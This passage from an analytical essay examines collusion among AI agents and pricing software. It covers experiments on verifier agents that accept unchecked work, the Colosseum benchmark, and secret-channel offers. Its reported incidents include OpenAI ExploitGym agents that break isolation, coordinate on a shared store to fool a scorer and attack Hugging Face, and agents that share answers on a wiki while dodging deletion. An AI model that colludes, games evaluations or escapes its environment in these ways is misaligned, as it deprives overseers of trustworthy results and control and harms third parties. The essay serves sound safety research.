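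The penalty result is weaker evidence than it looks. With the same 0.87 chance of correct work, a 10-point penalty for accepting without the log changes the payoffs.

| | B accepts | B rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **A accepts** | 7.4, 7.4 | 0, 10 |
| **A rejects** | 10, 0 | 2.6, 2.6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each agent gains 2.6 by rejecting, but the pair does better if both accept than if both reject. Joint rejection would be better for the pair only if the penalty exceeded 14.8 points. The agents also had only four episodes to notice an unexplained change in their scores. An audit message that named the violation worked better, though only GPT-6-Luna responded strongly.

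These results may not apply to every kind of task. Cahyono repeated most of the tests with five GPT-6-Luna pairs that searched databases instead of checking code. Collusion again continued in 12 of 25 episodes when the reward stopped without notice, but in only 1 of 25 when the agents were told it had stopped.

### Replacing one of the partners

Cahyono next replaced one colluder with a fresh copy of the same model, which had no memory of earlier episodes. With the reward stopped, the newcomer never accepted without the log in 294 verdicts, so no episode was collusive. But the remaining colluder still accepted without the log in 73% of its verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99% with DeepSeek and 56% with Gemini. Announcing that the partner was new did not change GPT-6-Luna's behavior.

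When the reward continued, collusion often returned. The newcomer always rejected in its first episode, then learned from its score to accept, as its predecessor had. The following table shows how many runs had two more collusive episodes within five episodes of the change.

| | One colluder kept | Both agents fresh |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Luna | 15 of 30 | 2 of 15 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
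| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 13 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Newcomer from a different model | 69 of 90 | 38 of 90 |

Collusion could therefore still return when the newcomer used a different model, although the combination of models mattered, as it did in Lee's pricing experiment. It returned in all 15 runs when a DeepSeek newcomer joined a Gemini colluder, but in only 6 of 15 when a Gemini newcomer joined a GPT-6-Luna colluder.

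The Q-learning sellers that Eschenbaum and colleagues tested stopped colluding when they met new partners, because what they had learned applied to only one rival. The language-model agents that colluded had learned to accept a summary as good enough, which they could do with any partner.

Replacing a partner also tests how far each agent's behaviour depends on the other's. While the reward continued, the remaining colluder could see from its results that the newcomer was rejecting good work, yet it still accepted the newcomer's work in 75%, 99% and 81% of verdicts for the three models. Because it hardly retaliated, the pair's behaviour looks more like a bad habit that both agents had than an agreement they enforced, and it would not be collusion under Harrington's definition, which requires rewards and punishments between the parties.

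That distinction should not reassure someone who relies on the checks very much, because an agent with a bad habit keeps it when paired with a new partner, whereas a cartel can collapse if one member defects.

### What the memory results mean for history-blind systems

Wiping both agents' memory ended collusion in all 45 histories. The models' weights had not changed during the game, so everything that sustained the collusion must have been in their context. This supports Drexler's advice to apply fixed systems to one problem at a time without a record of earlier ones.

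Removing part of the history was much less reliable. DeepSeek agents colluded in at least 99% of episodes whichever part Cahyono removed. GPT-6-Luna stopped colluding when it lost the past messages, but not when it lost its private reflections, which is where Shi, Zhang and Yang had looked for the loosening of the rule. A developer who clears only an agent's notes or only its chat history can't assume that the collusion has stopped.

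A short memory may be enough to prevent collusion. Cahyono tested this with five GPT-6-Luna pairs after the reward had stopped without notice. Pairs that remembered only their last two episodes colluded in none of 25 episodes. Pairs that remembered five colluded in 6 of the next 25 episodes and stopped once the rewarded episodes had dropped out of their memory. Pairs with a full history were still colluding in 18 of 25 episodes by the end.

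Wiping the agents' memory once does not permanently stop collusion if they keep their memory afterwards and the reward continues. When both agents were wiped and the reward stayed in place, collusion returned at least once within five episodes in 40% of GPT-6-Luna runs, 47% of Gemini runs and every DeepSeek run. To prevent the agents from carrying memory between episodes, a developer would have to start each episode with a fresh copy of each agent.

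The fresh agents rejected because they followed their instructions, even though rejecting lowered their scores. This explanation differs from the proof that history-blind players compete, which shows that such players end up in an equilibrium of a single round. In this game, that equilibrium is for both agents to accept, since accepting scores more whatever the partner does.

History-blindness would therefore stop protecting the user if a developer trained the model on these scores, because training would put the habit into the weights and wiping the memory would not remove it. Luo and colleagues similarly warn that rewarding correct verdicts in training would reinforce the behaviour they want to remove. Cao and Hu describe the same problem for pricing advice.

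The experiments also don't test Yudkowsky's claim that very capable systems could coordinate by predicting each other. The fresh agents ran the same model and had a shared interest in accepting, but did not accept. This shows only that these three models don't break a clear rule when first given the chance.

### Training agents to keep the rule

Wiping memory is expensive because agents on long projects need it. Luo and colleagues instead trained Qwen3.6-27B to follow the rule while remembering everything. During training, the agents still saw the original scores and feedback, but the training process used a different reward:

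| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log received, work correct | 1 | −1 |
| Complete log received, work wrong | −1 | 1 |
| Complete log not received | −1 | 0 |

An agent that has not received the log gets a higher reward for rejecting the work, however likely the work is to be correct, so there is no penalty to adjust as agents improve. Rejecting everything is not the best strategy, because a correct verdict based on the log earns more. A simple program checks whether the log arrived by searching the messages for its text, so the reward does not depend on another model's output.

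Training rewards each decision according to what it affects. A verdict gets its own reward, a message gets the average reward of the two verdicts, and a reflection gets the reward of the agent's next verdict. The training process runs the same tasks four times and compares each decision with the corresponding decision in the other three runs. It also rewards agents for doing their own tasks correctly. Luo and colleagues found that after four rounds of training, agents solved 86.7% of tasks with this additional reward and 80.8% without it.

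After twelve rounds of training on 192 six-episode games, collusion fell from 65% of episodes to 1% on new tasks. The share of tasks solved barely changed (87.0% before, 86.5% after). The trained agents were still told that most of their rejections were "wrong". After such feedback, they wrote a reflection loosening the rule in 32% of cases, down from 78% before training, and they rarely acted on these reflections.

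A trained agent also resisted an untrained partner, accepting work without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, while the partner did so in 69%. This gives some support to Drexler's idea that one dependable critic can spoil a deception, provided that a single rejection is enough to block the work.

The trained agents accepted 92.3% of the time when the complete log arrived, so they had not simply learned to reject everything. But when the log cannot arrive, agents that follow the rule reject all work, including the 87% that is correct, so somebody still has to notice that the rule is unworkable. Luo and colleagues trained and tested the agents in one game. The effect held when the rule was reworded and the message limits changed, but they leave open whether it extends to other rules. The method also needs evidence that a program can check, so it would suit a rule that tests must pass before a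 reviewer approves code better than a rule that an argument must be convincing.

Cahyono removed the cause more directly by announcing that the channel could now carry complete logs, then planted faults in one agent's work. The colluders accepted only 2 of 135 faulty pieces. Cahyono appears to have scripted the delivery of the logs, so the test shows that colluders will read a log they are given, but not that they would insist on getting one. The Qwen3.6 agents that could send complete logs often didn't insist on getting them.

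### Measuring collusion by what agents do

The verdicts in the verification game reveal collusion, but it is harder to see when a team can divide its work in many ways. *Colosseum* measures collusion by regret, the amount by which a result falls short of a better one. Its tasks include assigning software jobs, scheduling meetings and transferring patients between hospitals, and each combination of choices has a known score.

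Suppose F(x) is the team's score when it makes choices x, and x* is what it would choose without collusion. A group of two or more agents is collusive by at least Δ if its choices reduce the score by that much:

F(x*) − F(x) ≥ Δ

*Colosseum* also measures which agents benefit from the result. An agent's own regret is how much more it could have scored by changing only its own choice. The colluding group's advantage is the other agents' average regret minus the colluders' average regret. If two colluders could each have gained 1 point by choosing differently and the other agents could each have gained 3, the colluders' advantage is 2.

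In the main experiment, two agents on a team received a private channel that the others could not see. Nobody suggested that they use it against the team. For each of 19 models, the experimenters compared these runs with runs in which every agent used one public channel. GPT-5.4 scored the messages for collusion from 0 to 5.

| Compared with no private channel | No suggestion to collude | Told to maximise the pair's joint reward |
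|---|---|---|
| Models in which the pair's advantage rose | 11 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
| Models whose messages scored at least 1 point higher | 2 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

*Colosseum* interprets the left-hand column as hidden collusion, in which agents take advantage of the team without saying so. But if the private channel had no effect, the advantage would still rise in about half of the models by chance. It would rise in 11 or more of the 19 models about a third of the time, but in 15 or more only about 1% of the time, so the right-hand column is much better evidence.

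An advantage can also come from ordinary cooperation. In one private exchange that *Colosseum* gives as an example of unprompted collusion, an agent tells its partner which job it is taking and suggests that they avoid duplicating work. *Colosseum* acknowledges that it cannot fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of giving two agents an extra way to communicate.

The evidence that agents' messages did not match their actions is more convincing. Models with higher scores for collusive messages did not tend to gain a larger advantage, whether the agents had been told to favour themselves (correlation −0.14) or not (−0.24). Agents sometimes planned in detail to exploit the team and then chose ordinary actions. Plans can fail because the partners coordinate badly or because nothing within their control would benefit them.

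In the hospital task, colluding groups that included the agent in charge of shared resources usually achieved their aims, while groups of ordinary departments often didn't. A developer with limited time for monitoring would do well to start with agents that allocate resources or grant permissions. In further tests, auditing the private channel and checking agents' claims against shared records both reduced collusion significantly.

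### Choosing an unfair advantage

*Colosseum* gave its agents a private channel without offering them a choice, whereas Zeng and Rudzicz tested whether agents would choose one. In their bluffing game, whose scores met the weak definition of collusion, they offered an agent either a secret message channel or secret strategic hints. An agent that accepted had to choose a partner, who could refuse.

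The standard offer explicitly described the tool as secret and unfair to the other players. Ten of twelve models accepted it at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused it, but their responses depended heavily on how the offer was worded.

| Model and tool | Offer says it is unfair | Neutral description |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, channel | 0% | 58% |
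| Qwen2.5-72B, hints | 0% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, channel | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, hints | 0% | 49% |

The neutral wording still described access as private and exclusive. Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, showed the same pattern. Somebody who wants agents to collude has no reason to label the means unfair, so testing only with the explicit label can make a model look safer than it is.

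Refusing an unfair tool doesn't always show that a model is responding to the unfairness. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also refused a strategic analysis tool that was openly available to every player on equal terms, while Qwen2.5-72B accepted it every time, so only Qwen's refusals depended on whether the tool was fair.

Some agents may have accepted the channel as within the rules because the standard offer attributed it to the game's designer. Without that attribution, acceptance fell from 100% to 52% for GPT-4.1 and from 100% to 0% for Qwen2.5-7B, but most other models still accepted. Raising ethical concerns in the offer had a much larger effect, reducing acceptance among the larger models to between 0% and 16%.

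A partner that refuses can stop an alliance from forming. GPT-4.1 always accepted the secret hints, but it chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner 97% of the time, and Claude refused. Only 3% of GPT-4.1's offers led to an alliance. This fits Drexler's view that varied systems make conspiracies harder, but the only protection here was Claude's refusal, and Claude might have accepted a more tactful offer.

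Zeng and Rudzicz used four small models to study alliances between agents. In the bluffing game, a player can challenge the previous player's claim. Partners challenged in 97.6% of the cases where they could before they got a private channel, and in 30.7% afterwards. About three-quarters of their messages included a promise not to challenge each other, and a similar share revealed the sender's cards. Here the agents' actions matched their words. The strategic hints also reduced challenges, but they included explicit advice that partners should not challenge each other, so that result mainly shows that the agents followed the advice.

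### Copies that fail to cooperate

The theory of cooperation between copies suggests that identical systems should work together easily. In August 2026, a research team at Anthropic published eight experiments in which several copies of Claude shared an environment. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026) describes one in which three copies, each on its own virtual machine, worked on the same Python program on a fourth machine. Each copy had instructions to convert the program into a different programming language (ThaiCERT, *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other*, 2026).

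The three copies could not all carry out their instructions on the same program. They fought over the shared workspace and, according to ThaiCERT, attacked one another with malware. *When AI Agents Clash* describes sabotage and escalation. An agent reasoning as Hofstadter proposed might have realised that the others would think as it did and that fighting would leave all three worse off.

The experiment is a counterexample to the idea that copies of a model will automatically take each other's side. These copies had the same weights but different tasks, and the tasks determined how they behaved. This supports Drexler's recommendation to give systems opposed objectives, even when a developer has only one model. The experiment is weaker evidence about whether copies could collude against a person, because the instructions gave them almost nothing to gain by cooperating.

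The agents reached a truce, but the users who had set the tasks still lost out. When three agents stop attacking each other, each may settle for less than its user asked for, and a truce on those terms would itself be a form of collusion.

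## Cases observed outside the laboratory

Outside the laboratory, investigators must rely on whatever records the systems leave behind. Unlike researchers running an experiment, they may not know which agents took part or what each could see, and they cannot repeat the events under different conditions. Records exist for pricing software, which companies have used for years, and for groups of AI agents that communicated in 2026 even though their developer meant to keep them apart.

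### Petrol stations in Germany

German petrol stations have to report every price change to a federal agency, which publishes the data almost immediately. Software that automatically sets petrol prices became widely available there in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used this market for what they call the first empirical analysis of how such software affects competition.

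Nobody publishes a list of the stations that use the software, so the researchers had to infer which ones did. They looked for structural breaks, or dates when a station's behaviour changed abruptly, using measures that the software would probably alter, such as how often the station changed its price and how quickly it responded to a rival. Most of the breaks fell around the time the software became widely available. This supports the method, because unrelated events such as a new manager would have produced breaks throughout the period.

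Stations also choose whether to adopt the software. A station might adopt it because its local market is changing, and that change might have raised its margin (the pump price minus the wholesale cost) anyway. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption by each brand's headquarters to predict which stations would adopt, since a brand's nationwide decision is unlikely to depend on conditions around any one station.

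In a January 2021 draft, Assad and colleagues reported that margins at German petrol stations rose after the stations adopted pricing algorithms, but only at stations that had competitors. In a December 2020 draft, they looked separately at markets with exactly two stations and found that margins rose only if both had adopted the algorithms.

| Market | Who adopted | Margins |
|---|---|---|
| One station | That station | No increase |
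| Two stations | One of them | No increase |
| Two stations | Both | Increase |

The pattern in the table suggests that the software raised margins by changing how the two stations competed with each other. Better demand forecasting should also have raised margins at stations without competitors, and exploiting slower rivals should have raised them at a station that adopted the software alone.

The first public draft, from August 2020, put the increase at about 28% when both stations adopted, and about 9% across all stations with competitors. As draft figures, these are a rough guide to the size of the effect. For a station that had been earning 8 cents a litre, a 28% increase would add about 2.2 cents a litre, or €1.12 on a 50-litre tank.

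Margins did not start to rise until about a year after the software had spread through a market. The researchers took this as a sign that the programs had gradually learned not to undercut each other. The delay favours some kind of learning over the simpler explanation that software reacts faster than people, because faster reactions would probably have raised margins sooner. Faster reactions can still make collusion possible without any learning. In the pricing game from the first section, collusion fails if the discount factor is 0.5 over the time a rival needs to respond. If software halves that time, the discount factor becomes √0.5, or about 0.71, which is above the threshold of 0.57, and the same two firms can keep prices high.

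The pricing programs at German stations can't have learned to collude the way Q-learning programs did in simulations, where a typical session took about 850,000 rounds. A station that changes its price 20 times a day would need about 116 years to complete that many. If the German programs learned to collude within a year, they used a more efficient method, or the managers who adjusted their settings did some of the learning.

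The study can't show whether the programs rewarded and punished each other, because nobody forced one of these stations to cut its price to see how the other would react. Clark and Ershov (2023), who both worked on the study, conclude only that adoption "may have softened competition". The study is still the best evidence that pricing software has raised prices by changing how sellers compete, because it compares adopters with similar stations in a different competitive position.

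### Landlords with a common adviser

Both stations in a market may have bought the same product. Clark and Ershov discuss whether a software supplier could act as the hub of a cartel, with the firms that adopt its product as the spokes. The firms would then not need to respond to each other, because the supplier would set all their prices.

The best-known example is RealPage, an American company whose software recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024 the US Department of Justice and several states sued it, alleging that competing landlords gave RealPage confidential data about their rents and leases and that its software used the data to recommend higher rents. A landlord could benefit from this without seeing competitors' confidential rents or knowing who else used the software.

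Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim tested for coordination among landlords in a working paper, *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*. They found that buildings using pricing software raised rents more in booms and cut them more in downturns than other buildings in the same market. That looks like better pricing. But they also found that a model in which landlords maximise their joint profits fitted the rents better than one in which each maximises its own. They estimated that coordination added about $25 a month to the rent of each affected home. In December 2024 the White House Council of Economic Advisers put the cost at $70 a month. Calder-Wang and Kim's figure seems the better estimate, since they tested directly whether landlords were pricing independently, but it depends on their model of how tenants choose homes.

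In November 2025 the Justice Department and RealPage proposed a settlement in which the company admitted no wrongdoing. RealPage would stop using competitors' confidential data to recommend rents, and any confidential data it used to train its models would have to be at least 12 months old. It would also remove or redesign features that limited price cuts and accept a court-appointed monitor. Because the parties settled, the court did not rule on whether the software was illegal.

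These terms resemble Drexler's advice to give each system only the information its task requires. They also rightly target the adviser, since a ban on messages between landlords would not have stopped the arrangement. A developer has the same problem if one model advises both the writer and the reviewer of a piece of code.

### A message board among isolated agents

In July 2026, OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to break into a program using one specified flaw. The company launched tens of thousands of agents, each in a separate environment, and meant them to have no contact with each other. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into with the specified flaw. Agents given one of these impossible tasks often started looking for a way to cheat.

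Three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, which study the risks of AI systems, later spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and private reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the agents found each other. They all fetched software from one internal store, where each could see traces of what others had fetched. Late on 8 July, an agent with an impossible task realised that it could leave a short message there, and used one to ask for help.

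Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Among these, the investigators counted about 37,000 messages in which agents shared information or ideas and about 19,000 in which they asked a question or made a request.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents were already communicating through the store in May. On 6 July the company replaced the store with a fresh copy, which erased all the messages on an earlier board. It restarted its experiments the next day, and within about 20 hours of the first recorded runs, the new agents were communicating again. Erasing the messages did not help for long because the agents could still write to the store and still had impossible tasks. In Cahyono's experiment, by contrast, fresh copies of an agent usually stopped breaking the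 rule, at least at first.

### What the agents wanted

The agents were trying to get passing scores on tasks they could not do. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) notes that the agents found a universal cheat within four hours. But they doubted it would work, because they had concluded from a paper about the benchmark that the scorer would read a record of their actions and fail any agent that had obtained the answer in the wrong way.

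Hundreds of agents spent days on projects to fool a check they wrongly believed OpenAI ran. OpenAI would have accepted the answer they already had. The agents mostly ran one model and had read the same paper, so having more of them did little to correct the mistake, as with AI judges that make the same errors as each other.

The attack on Hugging Face grew out of these projects. The agents were looking for data that might show how the scorer worked. Once one agent had shown that it could reach private data there, hundreds stopped their other work and joined in. About 700 agents took part in total, including more than 90% of the 533 that had been using the board for at least four hours beforehand.

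An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour found overlapping motives. It classed 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 as looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts, 25 as following an assignment from another agent, and 21 as wanting to help their peers. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these labels in detail.

Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Their conduct meets the definition of collusion used here, because they worked together for higher scores against instructions they understood. OpenAI lost a trustworthy test result, and Hugging Face, which had no part in the test, suffered an intrusion.

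### How the group held together

About ten hours after the board began, the agent that founded it gave its notes to another agent with the same task and a much larger budget. The second agent became the main organiser. While it was active, it sent about 10% of all assignments on the board, and other agents passed on its instructions. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that originated with it.

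The agents also developed rules for working together. They announced who owned a shared resource, asked others to hold off from changing it, and gave each other time to veto a plan. In one case, the owner of a shared file had stopped responding and the file had disappeared. A teammate considered how long others had waited in similar situations, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate. Other attempts worked less well, such as a proposal that gave agents only about 40 seconds to object.

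Some agents risked their own scores by running experiments that could leave them unable to finish, because the results might help others. Wijk and colleagues noticed no free-riding, though an economist would expect agents to leave such work to others. Explicit trades were rare.

The sacrifices were often smaller than they look. Many volunteers were close to the end of their budgets or believed they had already seen the answer in a way that would disqualify them. "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational," one reasoned. But a purely selfish agent would have no reason to help, so these agents must have given some weight to what others gained. Suppose an agent has a 20% chance of passing and its experiment would raise the chances of 300 others by 0.1 percentage points each. By volunteering, it would give up 0.2 expected passes of its own and add 0.3 among the others, so it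 should volunteer if it values every agent's score equally.

The agents may have learned this attitude from OpenAI. According to Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”*, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown has said that the company now sometimes trains models alongside other agents, giving them tools to message each other and encouraging them to achieve objectives together. A researcher also told Wijk and colleagues that the agents had received some training in collaboration, though the investigators did not examine it. The incident is therefore weak evidence that capable systems will cooperate without being trained to, and better evidence that cooperation learned in training can appear where the developer has forbidden contact.

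The ExploitGym incident also shows how easily instances of one model understand each other. About 95% of the agents ran the same internal research model, and most of the rest ran GPT-5.6 Sol. They often understood messages that seemed too short to make sense on their own. Two agents independently invented personal mailboxes about five hours apart and gave them similar names. We would expect such parallel choices from Hofstadter's argument about copies. But the agents relied on tens of thousands of messages to organise their work, so the incident does not show that they could have coordinated only by predicting each other, as Yudkowsky's argument requires. The copies of Claude that sabotaged each other in Anthropic's experiment had conflicting tasks, whereas one ExploitGym agent could pass without making it harder for another to pass.

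Like those in *Colosseum*, these agents planned much more than they achieved. By 13 July they had not found a general way to fool the scorer they imagined. Wijk and colleagues find it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

### Answers on an abandoned wiki

On 4 September 2026, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* on collusion.wiki. They had found about 18,000 posts by AI agents, mostly on DSE Wiki, a German-language site for programmers that people had almost stopped using. The agents used more than 3,700 names. The researchers think these agents were probably separate from the group that attacked Hugging Face.

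The agents were answering timed questions by searching the web, usually five questions to a task. In one example, the agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question, a break of 43 and a half minutes, and then 65 seconds for the second question. It could prepare during the break but did not know what the next question would be. Many agents received questions that others had already answered. An agent that learned its next question from the wiki could work on it for the whole break, which was 40 times as long as the official limit.

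The first successful posts on DSE Wiki, on 24 May, were lists of useful links. According to an earlier copy of the report on collusion.wiki, the agents started messaging each other explicitly on 16 June. Over the next seven days they made around 13,000 edits, asking for answers, pooling results, and sharing ways around the restrictions on them.

A human administrator thought the agents' wiki pages were spam and deleted about 100 a day, while the agents created about 400 a day (both figures are from Gulf News' *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet*). One agent noticed that he was deleting them in alphabetical order and named a backup page so that he would reach it last. The wiki gave the agents a shared memory that could outlast any individual agent.

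Von Arx and colleagues define "collude" as cooperating to gain an advantage on a task in a way the developers did not intend. Like the definition used here, theirs covers task scores and doesn't require secrecy, but it is looser in one respect, because an action can be unintended without harming the developer. A list of public links might do no damage by itself, although the agents were not supposed to write to the internet at all. Sharing answers clearly did harm, since the scores no longer measured what each agent could do alone. If the tasks were part of training, OpenAI may also have rewarded agents for copying.

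The researchers are not sure whether the tasks belonged to training or testing. They could see what the agents wrote on the wiki but not their private reasoning, and some deleted pages cannot be recovered. Their evidence that the agents were OpenAI's is strong but indirect. Many of the names referred to the company, and 98.5% of about 17,000 edits came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI uses heavily. Visits from OpenAI addresses began on 21 June, and the agents almost entirely stopped posting the next day. When the report appeared, OpenAI had not confirmed that the agents were its own and said it was reviewing the findings.

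It is also unclear how so many agents came to use the same obscure site. Perhaps one agent posted there and others found its pages through ordinary searches. Or agents running the same model, looking for somewhere to write, may have reasoned alike and chosen the same site. The second would be a modest but real example of coordination by similar reasoning. We can't determine which is right from the posts alone, but we might from the agents' private reasoning.

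### How the cases compare with the six conditions

The table sets each case against the six conditions that Drexler thinks help or hinder collusion.

| Condition | Petrol stations | Rental software | Hugging Face attack | Wiki |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | Two in the clearest cases | Many landlords, one adviser | About 700 of 1,200 on the board | Over 3,700 names |
| Is a partial group enough? | No, both had to adopt | Yes | Yes | Yes |
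| Histories and objectives | Similar software, rival owners | Same software, rival owners | Mostly one model, similar tasks | Probably one company's models, overlapping tasks |
| Communication | Public prices | Data sent to the adviser | Forbidden, but open in practice | Forbidden, but open in practice |
| Repetition and visibility | Many visible price changes a day | Frequent rents, visible to the adviser | Days of work on a shared board | Weeks of public posts |
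| Common knowledge | Prices, but perhaps not who used software | Partial | High | High |

Most entries describe conditions that Drexler says help collusion. This is consistent with his list but tests only half of it, since none of these cases had varied systems making single decisions with little information. The duopoly result supports one of his conditions more directly, because a single station without the software was enough to keep margins from rising.

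The large number of agents fits less well with Drexler's expectation that more actors make collusion harder, because the boards became more useful as they grew. Unlike a petrol station that undercuts its rival, an agent gained nothing by staying off a board, and each agent that joined added information. Adding agents to such a system gives the developer more to monitor without giving any agent a reason to expose the others.

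One agent judged the activity around Hugging Face malicious and decided to stay out of it. This did not stop the others, because a refusal stops a conspiracy only if the conspirators need the agent that refuses or if that agent tells someone. If each of the 700 attackers had independently had a 1% chance of alerting a person, the chance that none would do so would have been about 0.1%. Agents that mostly run one model are far from independent, so the real chance of silence would be higher. A channel for reporting problems, and a reward for using it, would still give a developer some of the benefit that Drexler expects from defectors.

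These incidents count most against Drexler's assumption that developers can control what information reaches each system. OpenAI intended its agents to have no contact with one another, but they made contact more than once. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Drexler expected developers to limit communication for ordinary engineering reasons, but they also have ordinary engineering reasons to let all their agents use one package store or search the web.

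This weakens his argument about oracles less than it weakens his wider forecast. A critic that reads one answer, returns one verdict and then stops can leave a message only in that verdict. The ExploitGym agents, by contrast, had software tools and budgets that let many of them run for days.

### What the records leave open

Intent is hard to establish from any of these records. Petrol data contain prices but not the programs' code or the managers' reasons for buying the programs. The records of the ExploitGym agents are much better because they include private reasoning, in which agents said they wanted to fool an automated scorer and did not mention fooling people. But a model's stated reasons may not be what drives its behaviour. Wijk and colleagues also had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, and they warn that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reviewing,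 some of which ran the same model.

Comparison groups are a bigger problem. The petrol study has stations without competitors and pairs in which only one station adopted, but the 2026 incidents have no comparison group. The investigators' dataset contains only agents that had interacted with the board, so it can't show how agents with the same tasks behaved without it. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents, and if that means 20,000 or more, at most 6% of them used the board. The others may never have found it, had tasks they could solve, or seen it and kept away. These explanations have different implications for how readily such models collude.

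The reason the attack ended is unclear. Around 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents stopped running at once, including all eleven that an automated analysis had identified as the main coordinators. Activity then fell sharply. This might mean that a group of agents depends heavily on a few organisers, which would be useful for a developer to know. But the attack had also failed to produce what the agents were looking for, and the remaining agents may have stopped for that reason.

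Researchers also see only the cases that somebody happens to find. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes how volunteers found further sites after the wiki report appeared. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) traces agent activity on a web security service back to at least 6 March and links some of it to the groups already attributed to OpenAI. The wiki agents were easy to recognise because they wrote readable messages in public and often used OpenAI's name. Agents that used a private channel, or hid their messages in ordinary work, would be much harder to find. On the other hand, nobody reports on agents that could have communicated but didn't. The known cases therefore establish that this kind of collusion happens, but not how often.

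A developer could answer some of these questions by rerunning the tasks with the shared store closed, with several different models, or with a way for agents to report a broken task. Outsiders can't do this with the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI deactivated it after the incident and barred its own researchers from using it.
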